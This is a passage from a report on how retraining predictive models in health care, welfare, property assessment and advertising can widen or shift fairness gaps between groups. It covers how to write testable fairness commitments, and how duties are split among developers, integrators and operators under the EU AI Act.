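Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on the latest batch "consistently amplified" gaps between groups. Their averages support this for age and education, and weakly for income, but contradict it for sex, where retraining on the latest batch produced the smallest gap of all. It also produced a smaller gap in selection rates by sex (16 points) than retraining on all the data (18). Never retraining the model was usually the worst choice for fairness in these data, giving the widest gap in true positive rates for sex and education and tying for the widest on income.

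The batches were small, which weakens any ranking of the strategies. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 participants, so an average batch held about 16 to 30 people, perhaps half of them girls. A few unusual children could shift a gap by several points. The random sample had about as many weekly records as the latest batch, but they came from many more children, which may be why it did about as well as all the data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of using recent records from the effect of using few people.

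The models were also weak predictors. One common measure is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen high-risk week above a randomly chosen low-risk one; guessing would give 50 percent. The result was about 60 percent for the models that were never retrained or were retrained on only the latest batch, and 64 to 65 percent for the others.

An update can also change what happens to individuals while every group average stays the same. Bilionis and colleagues counted a *flip* whenever two consecutive model versions gave different predictions for the same week, and called a participant's predictions unstable if more than 20 percent of them flipped. Predictions were unstable for 5.2 percent of girls and 4.2 percent of boys. They were also unstable for 5.4 percent of participants in lower-income households, compared with 3.6 percent in higher-income ones, and for 4.2 percent of older participants,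 compared with 1.3 percent of younger ones. These differences are small in absolute terms. If half of the 496 participants were girls, the difference between the sexes would be about two children.

### Simulated intensive care

An earlier simulation, published by Akhil Vaid and colleagues in 2023, found much larger harm from retraining, but it measured overall performance rather than fairness gaps. They used 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate hospitals that act on a model's predictions of death or kidney injury and then train on the resulting records. In those records, successful treatment makes high-risk patients look low-risk.

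After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, adds that the researchers held the true positive rate at 90 percent, so the whole loss was extra false alarms. If the original model had correctly left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged, the retrained one would have left between 49 and 73 unflagged.

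A model can also make the data less reliable for another model. When the simulated hospitals first used a kidney injury model and then trained a new model to predict death, the new model lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity. When they used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

Retraining helped in a study where predictions could not affect care. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* replays emergency department records from 2018 to 2023 with a model first fitted to data from 2016 and 2017. The model's chance of ranking an admitted patient above one who was not admitted was 87.5 percent without retraining and about 89 percent with it. Retraining every quarter worked no better than every half-year. These figures cover all patients combined, so they don't show whether the gain reached every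 group.

### Amsterdam's failed correction

Amsterdam found a gap in its welfare model, Smart Check, and corrected it before using the model on live cases. The city had trained the model on records of past investigations. More than 50 percent of those records were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

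The city then reweighted the training records. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the rest. The retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups, but the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

From June to August 2023, the city ran the corrected model on all incoming applications, this time with real investigations. The bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed from what caseworkers had achieved. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

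The correction worked on one set of applications and failed on the next. This was not drift through retraining, because the city never retrained the model on data from the pilot. But a developer who reapplies the same weights at every retraining takes the same risk each time.

Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The model had learned from records in which half the cases were positive, so its cut-off was too low. That explains the extra investigations but not the change in direction. The city's choice of measure may have contributed. The city wanted to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flags, which equals the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group's applications that don't deserve investigation. If the false positive rate is 20 percent, the model wrongly flags 10 percent of a group when half of the group's applications deserve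 investigation, and 14 percent when only 30 percent do. This measure can therefore drift when outcome rates change, like the selection rates that Asiaee and Aryan analyse.

The live model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, who had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. This may be a coincidence, or it may reflect how investigators judge cases, since they decide which flags count as wrong. The city could not compare the model with the caseworkers directly during the pilot because the model had replaced their screening. When the city later reran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly.

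### House values, benefits and credit

Cook County's property valuations provide the best longitudinal evidence from outside medicine. The county revalues a third of its territory each year with a newly fitted model. In Liu's measure of fairness, a negative slope means the county over-assesses cheap homes.

Liu estimated how each of seven reassessments between 2019 and 2025 changed this slope. The largest change was an improvement of 0.22 in Chicago in 2021, when a machine-learning model with richer data replaced the old regressions and manual adjustments. But that was a new system, not a retraining. Only two reassessments replaced the new model's values with values from a later version. In the northern suburbs in 2025, the slope improved by 0.105. In Chicago in 2024, it got worse by 0.051, but the standard error was 0.061, so the true change could have been zero.

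The Chicago reassessment is still interesting because later versions of the county's model dropped a correction used in 2021. That correction sorted homes into bands by predicted value and shifted the bands towards recent sale prices to "prevent regressivity in assessment". The table compares the new values in three reassessment years. Its last column shows how much lower the ratio of assessed value to price would be, at that slope, for a home that sold for twice as much as another.

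| Chicago reassessment | Slope | Average error | Shortfall for the dearer home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, old system | −0.45 | 40.0% | 27% |
| 2021, new model with correction | −0.21 | 28.0% | 14% |
| 2024, new model without correction | −0.29 | 28.7% | 18% |

Between 2021 and 2024, the average error hardly changed, but about a third of the improvement in fairness disappeared. A test of accuracy alone would have missed this. The loss of the correction step is an obvious possible cause, but house prices also changed between the two reassessments, and Liu cannot isolate the step's effect because the county has not published the predictions from before and after the correction.

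In the southern suburbs, retraining on accurate and recent records did not improve fairness. Prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods rose 24 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2022, but only 4 percent in 2023. The model had learned from the boom, so its 2023 values were too high in those neighbourhoods. For homes sold in 2023, the slope was −0.39 with the old values and −0.43 with the new ones. In Chicago, the same algorithm set values too low in the fastest-growing neighbourhoods, where prices kept rising.

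A British case could have shown whether retraining reduces unfairness in a live system. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an internal assessment from February 2024 that found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

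A second assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025. The model referred non-UK nationals for checks more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to reject the referred requests from non-UK nationals. It also referred some age groups more often than 35- to 44-year-olds, even though those referrals were less often correct. The department judged the concern of discrimination to be minimal but promised to retrain the model and measure the disparities again.

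A comparison of the disparities before and after that retraining would be valuable evidence. The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK, still cited the July 2025 assessment when it closed its inquiry into the model in August 2026. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) mentions no test of a retrained version.

The evidence on lending is weaker. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports racial gaps that varied by test year, from 1 to 3 points in selection rates and from 1 to 8 points in true positive rates. The shifts were largest in 2020 and 2021, the years in which the researchers simulated a recession, so the figures don't show what happened to real borrowers.

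### What can be attributed to retraining

Not all of these studies kept an unchanged version of the model to separate the effect of updates from the effect of changing cases. They also differ in whether anyone acted on the predictions, which determines whether feedback could occur.

| Case | Model in live use | Retrained on later data | Unchanged version for comparison | Gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
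| Surgical risk | No | No, recalibrated | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intensive care | Simulated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amsterdam | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cook County | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universal Credit | Yes | Promised | No | Yes |

The surgical and diabetes studies ran their models on old records, so no doctor or family acted on the predictions. Their results can include drift from changing patients and from fitting to the average, but not from selective labels, from training on a model's own labels or from interventions that work. Cook County used and retrained its model, but buyers and sellers set the prices the model learns from, so it has little influence on its training data. None of these studies measures how much feedback from a live model widens a gap between groups. The intensive care simulation suggests that the effect could be large, but it can't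 show which groups would be affected.

Small samples also make drift hard to measure, even when the design is good. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each with ten reporting periods and 1,250 people per period. Each audit tested whether updating had widened the gap in true positive rates by more than half a point, narrowed it by more than half a point or done neither. With a standard method of calculating the margin of error, 1,919 audits were inconclusive, 78 were right and 3 were wrong. Another method, with equally wide margins, gave 376 right answers and 43 wrong ones, including 13 that updating had narrowed the gap. These audits were far larger than the diabetes study, which had 496 participants in total.

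Chance also distorts the measured gap when the model starts out fair. Suppose a frozen model treats two groups equally and an updated one has a true gap of 5 points. Ceross and Zhu calculate that, with 500 relevant cases from one group and 2,000 from the other, the frozen model will show an average gap of about 2 points by chance, because random differences in either direction count as a gap. Chance rarely reverses the direction of the updated model's larger gap, so its measured average is almost exactly 5. The update therefore appears to have added 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate steadier but doesn't reduce this error, whereas having more cases in each period would.

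Measured drift can also depend on how records are weighted. Ceross and Zhu compared frozen and updated models that predicted employment from US census data, covering 29 states and ten waves of records. Updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when all records were weighted equally, but the same predictions showed the gap widening by 0.5 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. With either weighting, the updated models had a higher false positive rate for Black people than the frozen ones, by 0.6 points with equal weights and 1.1 points with population weights.

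## Writing commitments that an updated model can be tested against

If a developer can choose how to weight the records after seeing both results, as in the census example, they can always claim success. A commitment is testable only if it specifies such choices before the update.

Some developers have not chosen a fairness measure. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that some teams compared results across groups while others checked only accuracy. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 high-impact articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found that none evaluated a fairness measure.

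### The commitment record

The surgical company promised true positive rates within 5 points of each other. That is better than "treats groups equally", but it doesn't say which patients count or where the outcomes come from. A complete record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Patients who would return to hospital should be about equally likely to get a nurse's call, whichever group they belong to |
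| Measure | True positive rate: flagged patients who returned within 30 days ÷ all who returned |
| Groups | A and B, as recorded at admission; patients with no recorded group reported separately |
| Limit | At most 5 percentage points between the groups, and at least 75 percent in each |
| Population | All adults discharged after surgery at any hospital using the model |
| Decision threshold | Predicted risk of 20 percent, the same for both groups |
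| Data source | Hospital records for the latest four quarters, including returns to a different hospital; every discharge counts equally |
| Second limit | Shares of patients flagged at most 6 points apart, so that neither group takes up much more of the nurses' time |
| Order of priority | If both limits cannot hold, the limit on true positive rates comes first |
| Review date | 1 March each year, or sooner if either group's readmission rate moves by 5 points |
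| Who may change it | The hospitals' joint patient safety board; the company may only propose changes |

The release version meets this record. The version a year later does not, because its true positive rates are 8 points apart.

The entries for groups and population matter because they can greatly change a model's measured fairness. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict who has public health insurance in the US and evaluated each in 28 ways. The evaluations differed only in how they grouped people by race, whether they left out small groups, and which part of the population they tested. The unfairness score runs from 0 to 1 and is the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates. For 94.5 percent of the models, the choice of evaluation changed the score by at least 0.9.

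Very small groups probably account for much of that swing. One option took the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups. The smallest group supplied about 0.01 percent of the data, so a handful of people could move its rate from 0 to 100 percent. A comparison of two large groups would vary far less. Merging small groups is a common way to get steadier figures, but Simson and colleagues found that it can consistently hide how a model treats minorities.

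The limit has to specify a difference or a ratio, and Ferrara notes that this choice can affect the result. At release, the surgical model flagged 24.0 percent of group A and 18.4 percent of group B. The 5.6-point difference is within the record's 6-point limit, but group B's rate is 77 percent of group A's. That ratio would fail the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which treats a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of adverse impact.

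A poor data source can make a failing model look fair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data so that both groups had the same outcome rate. The usual measures then showed apparent parity. Data from audit studies, in which researchers typically send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's group, still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

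Protection commitments can be written in the same form. Amsterdam promised that an employee would check each flagged application. The measure would be the share of flagged applications checked before an investigation began, and the limit would be 100 percent.

### Choosing the measure from the harm

The choice of measure should start with the mistake that hurts people most. In the surgical case this is a missed patient, so the record uses the true positive rate. In a welfare check it is an investigation without cause, which suggests using the false positive rate or, as in Amsterdam, the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. If the harm is never hearing about a job or a home, the selection rate fits better. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) defends this approach because the measure then tracks the kind of case that is most harmful to the people affected.

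The developer also has to check whether the recorded outcomes are reliable. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) describes a US model that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because costs also reflected unequal access to care. Testing for equal true positive rates across groups, with high cost as the outcome, would not have revealed this. Comparing selection rates avoids the problem because it doesn't use recorded outcomes, but a perfectly accurate model can fail that test if the groups' real needs differ.

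Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures in 42 studies. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one considered whether the resulting decisions would do more good than harm. They advise against two popular choices:

- **Equalised odds as a single score.** It mixes true and false positive rates, so nobody can tell which error changed. They prefer to see the two rates side by side.
- **The gap in overall accuracy.** It treats all errors alike. The veterans' models show the danger, since they were more accurate for women while missing more of women's complications.

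The reviewers rated the measures by judgement and did not test them against each other. The review also criticises measures that depend on a cut-off, because people often choose cut-offs arbitrarily. That criticism applies to the surgical record too, but a patient gets a call only if the score passes the cut-off, so a measure without one would not capture the decision to call. The company should be able to justify its 20 percent cut-off rather than drop it.

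They also criticize parity itself, and would rather guarantee every group a minimum acceptable performance than pursue equal figures at all costs. The two approaches give different results for the surgical model after a year of updates. It catches more patients in both groups than it did at release, so it passes the 75 percent minimum and fails only the limit on the gap. Group A's larger gain doesn't harm group B if nurses have time for every flagged patient, but if time is short, extra calls to group A may mean fewer calls to group B. The record keeps both limits because the minimum also stops the company from closing the gap by serving group A much worse.

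Even a well-chosen measure can improve without benefiting patients much. UTICalc estimates the chance that a feverish young child has a urinary tract infection, and recommends taking urine through a catheter if the chance is at least 2 percent. Its 2022 version replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier infection. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* that these changes significantly narrowed the racial gap in true positive rates. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one.

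They then estimated the value of the care each version's advice would lead to. The estimated gap in this value between Black children and others fell by more than half, from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), so the result is only weak evidence of no benefit. The values were also based on the dollar costs of treatment, which may be a poor measure of what a child goes through.

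### Why promises conflict when outcome rates move

A developer may want to promise groups equal precision as well as equal error rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses one equation to show why this promise fails when the groups have different outcome rates. In the equation, *p* is the outcome rate, PPV is precision, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

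Among *N* people, the model correctly flags *p* × *N* × TPR. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people without the outcome gives:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose precision is 0.6 and the true positive rate 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | *p* = 0.10 | *p* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 100 | 200 |
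| Correctly flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 47 | 93 |
| People without the outcome | 900 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 5.2% | 11.7% |

The second group has more than twice the false positive rate, although the model catches the same share of cases in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

This was the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. At those rates, the equation gives a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants if precision and the true positive rate are equal across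 the groups.

A change in the field can create the same conflict after release. Suppose both groups start with an outcome rate of 10 percent, and the developer promises to keep precision within 5 points and false positive rates within 3. If the outcome rate in group A then rises to 20 percent and the model's error rates stay the same, its precision for group A rises from 60 to 77 percent. The developer has then broken the promise about precision while still keeping the one about false positives.

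If the developer retrains the model to bring group A's precision back to 60 percent while still catching 70 percent of cases, the false positive rate rises to 11.7 percent, which breaks the promise about false positives. If group B's results stay the same, the developer can keep both promises only if the model catches no more than 61 percent of group A's cases. Making both measures exactly equal across the groups would lower that limit to 31 percent.

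Changing the cut-off would not remove the problem, because the problem also affects the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: a given score should mean the same risk in each group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. The paper proves that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal outcome rates. They can hold approximately only if one of those two cases is approximately true.

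Limits with some tolerance allow outcome rates to differ between groups, and a developer can calculate by how much. For example, a model's precision might stay at 0.6 and its true positive rate at 0.7 in both groups. If one group's outcome rate stays at 10 percent, the other's can reach about 15 percent before their false positive rates differ by 3 percentage points.

Beyond that point someone has to choose which limit to keep, so the record needs an order of priority. In the surgical case, the rise in group A's readmission rate described earlier would break the limit on the share flagged but not the one on true positive rates. Under the record's order of priority, the company has to protect the true positive rates and bring the review forward. Without it, whoever runs the next retraining might close the gap in the share flagged instead.

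### When to revise a commitment

Changing a written commitment or the results reported against it is usually easier than changing the model. A company with an 8-point gap could appear to keep its commitment, without helping anyone, by raising its limit to 10 or dropping the hospital with the worst figures. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes two similar tactics: reporting only the attributes on which a model looks fair, and switching to a measure that it passes.

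Meta's settlement over housing advertisements is evidence for setting binding limits. Meta voluntarily extended the system it used for housing to job and credit advertisements, where it had no binding targets. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested one advertisement for a hair product under each label. When labelled as housing, the advertisement reached an audience that was 43 to 44 percent Black, close to the paper's estimate for the eligible audience. When it was labelled as credit or employment, the share was 55 to 60 percent, not far below the 60 to 65 percent without the system. That share still differed from the eligible audience by more than the 10 percent allowed for most housing advertisements. The test used one advertisement and three audiences, so it says little about the average, but it suggests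 that a company may do much less without a binding target.

A limit that nobody may revise would preserve any flaw in what it measures for as long as it applied, and the same settlement shows such a flaw. An independent reviewer verified that Meta had met its targets, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). But the targets count the total number of times an advertisement is seen, not the number of people who see it. Showing it once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. In 36 paired tests, Imana and colleagues found that the system reduced the number of people reached by about 10 percent on average. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the advertisement less.

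The best compromise is to allow changes to limits only at a review, and only for reasons that would hold whether or not the model is currently passing. Valid reasons include evidence that the measure misses the harm and a shift in outcome rates that makes two promises incompatible. The model's inability to keep meeting the limit is not a valid reason, because the limit exists to reveal that.

A change should also apply only to the future, so that a breach under the old record remains a breach. For at least one review period, the developer should report both the old and new measures for the release version and the current version. Suppose the hospitals start calling every patient over 80, whatever their score. The surgical company could reasonably ask to leave those patients out, since the model no longer decides whether they get a call. If the gap then falls from 8 points to 4, the board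 needs both figures to see that the drop came from excluding those patients rather than from a change in the model.

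## Who answers for an updated model: developers, field operators and regulators

Who answers for a broken commitment depends partly on who could have noticed the breach. In the surgical case, the hospitals' joint patient safety board sets the terms of the commitment, but it can't check alone whether the company is keeping them, because the company holds the old versions of the model and the hospitals hold the patient records.

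### What each side holds

| Needed to test the commitment | Who usually has it | What the other side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions of the model | Developer | Scores from the current version |
| Training code, including corrections for bias | Developer | Usually nothing |
| Results of the original tests | Developer | A summary in the instructions |
| The cut-off and working routine in use | Field operator | Whatever the operator reports |
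| Outcomes | Field operator | The ones the operator records and passes on |
| Group membership | Field operator, if anyone | Often nothing, for legal reasons |
| Complaints, and cases where staff overrode the model | Field operator | The few that someone forwards |

Either the company or the hospital can notice a problem it can't explain. Suppose a nurse sees fewer patients from group B on the call list than in the autumn. The cause could be a new version of the model, a change in the patients, or a cut-off that someone at the hospital raised. The company can check whether the model changed, and the hospital can check the other two. The company may see that its latest refit lowered group B's scores, but it can't tell whether the new scores are wrong until the hospitals send outcomes.

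The split between developers and operators also exists inside organisations that do both jobs. Amsterdam built and ran its welfare model, but the people who trained it still depended on the investigators' judgements. A city can, however, order its own departments to cooperate.

Sometimes a company that is neither the developer nor the operator makes the change, as with the mammography software update in the breast-screening case. The UK medicines regulator's expert group classes that case as drift. The label helps with detection but is less useful for deciding who should answer for the change, because "drift" sounds like something that happens to a model, whereas here somebody made a change and could have told the others about it.

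### How a commitment gets lost in the handover

Many models reach the operator through an *integrator*, a company that adapts a model or builds it into another product. Suppose the surgical company licenses its model to a firm that makes hospital record software. The firm thinks percentages will confuse busy staff, so it shows a red marker for patients above 25 percent risk and a green one for everybody else. Nurses call the patients marked red.

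The company's commitment assumed a cut-off of 20 percent. At that level, the model flagged 160 of 200 returning patients in group A and 76 of 100 in group B. If 10 of the flagged patients in group A and 16 in group B had scores between 20 and 25 percent, raising the cut-off to 25 percent would reduce the true positive rates to 75 percent and 60 percent, widening the gap from 4 points to 15.

Nobody in this chain has been careless by their own standards. The company still tests at the 20 percent cut-off and still finds a gap of 4 points. The software firm has never seen the commitment, and the hospital sees a coloured marker with no sign that a cut-off exists. A written commitment that names the cut-off would have exposed the mismatch, but only if the company had passed it to the firm with the model and the firm had passed it to the hospital.

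A hospital can become an integrator without meaning to. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that links four systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. System D allocates beds partly based on C's output. The vendor of A then recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent set of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance.

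System C may now perform worse, although its vendor has changed nothing. Suppose the recalibration moves 100 elderly patients from the high-risk class to the low-risk one, and 20 of them deteriorate after surgery. If C catches 90 percent of such cases with its tight alarm settings and 70 percent with its loose ones, it will catch 14 of the 20 instead of 18. The vendor of A can truthfully report an improvement for the elderly, and a fairness test of A alone would support that claim. Only the hospital knows that all four systems are connected, and it may have no one assigned to test them together.

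Integrators who build on general-purpose language models face a further difficulty, because the provider can replace the model after they have tested it. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a model and turns it into a recruiting tool. The tool sends the model a job description and a batch of CVs, with instructions the company wrote, and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company is responsible for any promise about how the tool treats men and women, because the model's provider never tested this use. If the provider then replaces the model, sometimes without changing its name, the promise rests on tests of a model the tool no longer uses.

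### Who checks for bias in practice

The best figures on this come from American hospitals. In January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues published a study using responses from 2,425 acute care hospitals, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*. The responses came from a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. About 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had checked for bias, so about 29 percent of all the hospitals both used such models and had checked them for bias.

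Hospitals that had less money and expertise, or that relied on outside developers, were less likely to check their models, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Yet a hospital that bought its model has more reason to test whether it suits local patients than one that built its own and knows something about the data behind it.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that nearly four in five hospitals used models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Hospitals were more likely to locally evaluate models for predicting inpatient risks than models for outpatient follow-up or billing. Nong and colleagues suggest that people may wrongly consider administrative tools low-risk. The surgical company's model, which decides who gets a phone call at home, would be among the outpatient follow-up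 models that hospitals are less likely to evaluate.

Later figures look much better. ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, found that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* gives the shares that evaluated it:

| | 2023 survey | 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals using predictive models | 65% | 71% |
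| Checked accuracy | 61% | 82% |
| Checked for bias | 44% | 74% |
| Monitored after launch | Not given | 79% |

Some of the large rise from 44 to 74 percent in a year may come from a difference in what the figures count. The 2023 figures cover only checks that a hospital ran on its own data, and Becker's mentions no such condition for 2024. ASTP also found that fewer hospitals evaluated all or most of their models this way. A hospital with a dozen models could therefore be counted in the 74 percent after checking one or two.

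Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that several entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This could mean that clinicians, data specialists and managers each examine a model from their own perspective, or that each assumes another has done it. The surveys rely on self-reporting, and none of these figures shows how many hospitals repeat a bias check when the vendor sends a new version, which is the most important number for this subject.

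### What the EU AI Act asks of each side

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between a *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and a *deployer*, who uses it professionally. These roughly match developer and field operator, but an integrator who sells the system under its own brand counts as the provider even if another company retrains the model inside it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows the Act with the EU's July 2026 amendments. The Act's strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include tools for choosing job applicants and some medical devices.

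Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a later change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment for such a change.

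Planned changes are exempt from this. Article 43 makes the exemption explicit for systems that continue to learn after sale, provided that the technical documentation describes the changes to the system and to its performance. The provider must also list planned changes in the instructions for use, so an operator who reads them should know roughly what kinds of updates to expect.

Whether a refit falls within the provider's plan therefore depends largely on how the plan is written. Suppose the surgical company had planned to refit its model every quarter and keep the gap in true positive rates within 5 points. The refits that produced a gap of 8 points would fall outside that plan, but would be covered by one that promised only that overall accuracy would not fall. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, since the breadth of the first assessment determines who has to reassess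 what later.

Even an unplanned update needs a new assessment only if it affects compliance or purpose, and the Act sets no maximum fairness gap. Providers must test against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand, and look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. A company with an 8-point fairness gap could argue that it still meets both requirements. A written limit would make that argument harder, so regulators have a reason to ask for one and some companies may have a reason to avoid it.

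Schnurr's example of a retailer shows how uncertain the boundary is. The retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If its personnel department starts using the system to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, that is likely to be a substantial modification. Several smaller changes are harder to classify:

- The department retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, and its performance shifts somewhat between demographic groups.
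- It lowers the shortlist cut-off, using a control that the vendor supplied.
- It starts using the system for every job it advertises.

The first of these is close to this report's central case, an ordinary retraining that nobody intended to change anything. In June 2026 its legal status still depended on guidelines that the EU had yet to issue. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series. All three have an interest in how broadly the EU interprets "substantial", though the retailer example doesn't obviously favour a broad or a narrow reading.

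#### Feedback loops

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against any such feedback loop that remains.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their training data for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The lender who never sees whether refused applicants would have repaid has this problem. This duty is separate from the rule on systems that "continue to learn". A company that refits its model by hand every quarter might say that rule does not apply, because each version stays fixed until the next release. That reading would exclude most of the feedback loops in this subject from the rule, but the company would gain little because Article 10 would still apply. Neither article specifies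 how much of a feedback loop a provider may leave in place.

#### When an operator becomes the provider

Under Article 25, an operator who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider stops being the provider of that system. If the retailer's retraining counted as a substantial modification, the retailer would have to assess the system, keep the technical documentation and monitor the results, jobs it probably expected the vendor to do.

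Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider in that situation must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about the system's known limitations and failures, and give it targeted access for testing. Providers that breach these duties can now be fined. A provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exemption matters for general-purpose models because a company that builds a recruiting tool on one may find that the licence forbids high-risk uses and that the model's provider has no duty to help it.

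Article 25 sensibly keeps responsibility from disappearing by making whoever changes the system answer for it, but it may discourage repairs. A hospital that retrains the model on its own patients' data to fix a widening gap risks becoming a provider, whereas it remains an operator if it does nothing. The original vendor can reduce this risk by including local recalibration among its planned changes, but it has little commercial reason to do so if it would rather sell the recalibration itself.

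#### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which could involve the vendor of System A in Schnurr's hospital. If a provider has reason to think its system no longer complies, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform operators.

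Operators have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and make sure any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. If an operator has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

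These duties don't fit together perfectly. Article 72 refers to data that operators "may" provide, and under Article 26, operators monitor on the basis of the instructions. If the surgical company's instructions don't tell hospitals to record returns by group, a hospital can follow them faithfully and have nothing to send, which leaves the company unable to measure the gap. The provider can prevent this because, under the Act, it writes the instructions. An instruction to send the four counts for each group every quarter would do much to solve the problem.

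Article 27 places an extra duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some other operators, such as lenders that use high-risk credit scores. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it may harm and what they will do if that happens. They must update the assessment when they consider it outdated. A new version of the model could make it outdated, but operators can respond only if they know about the new version.

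### Later deadlines and wider access to sensitive data

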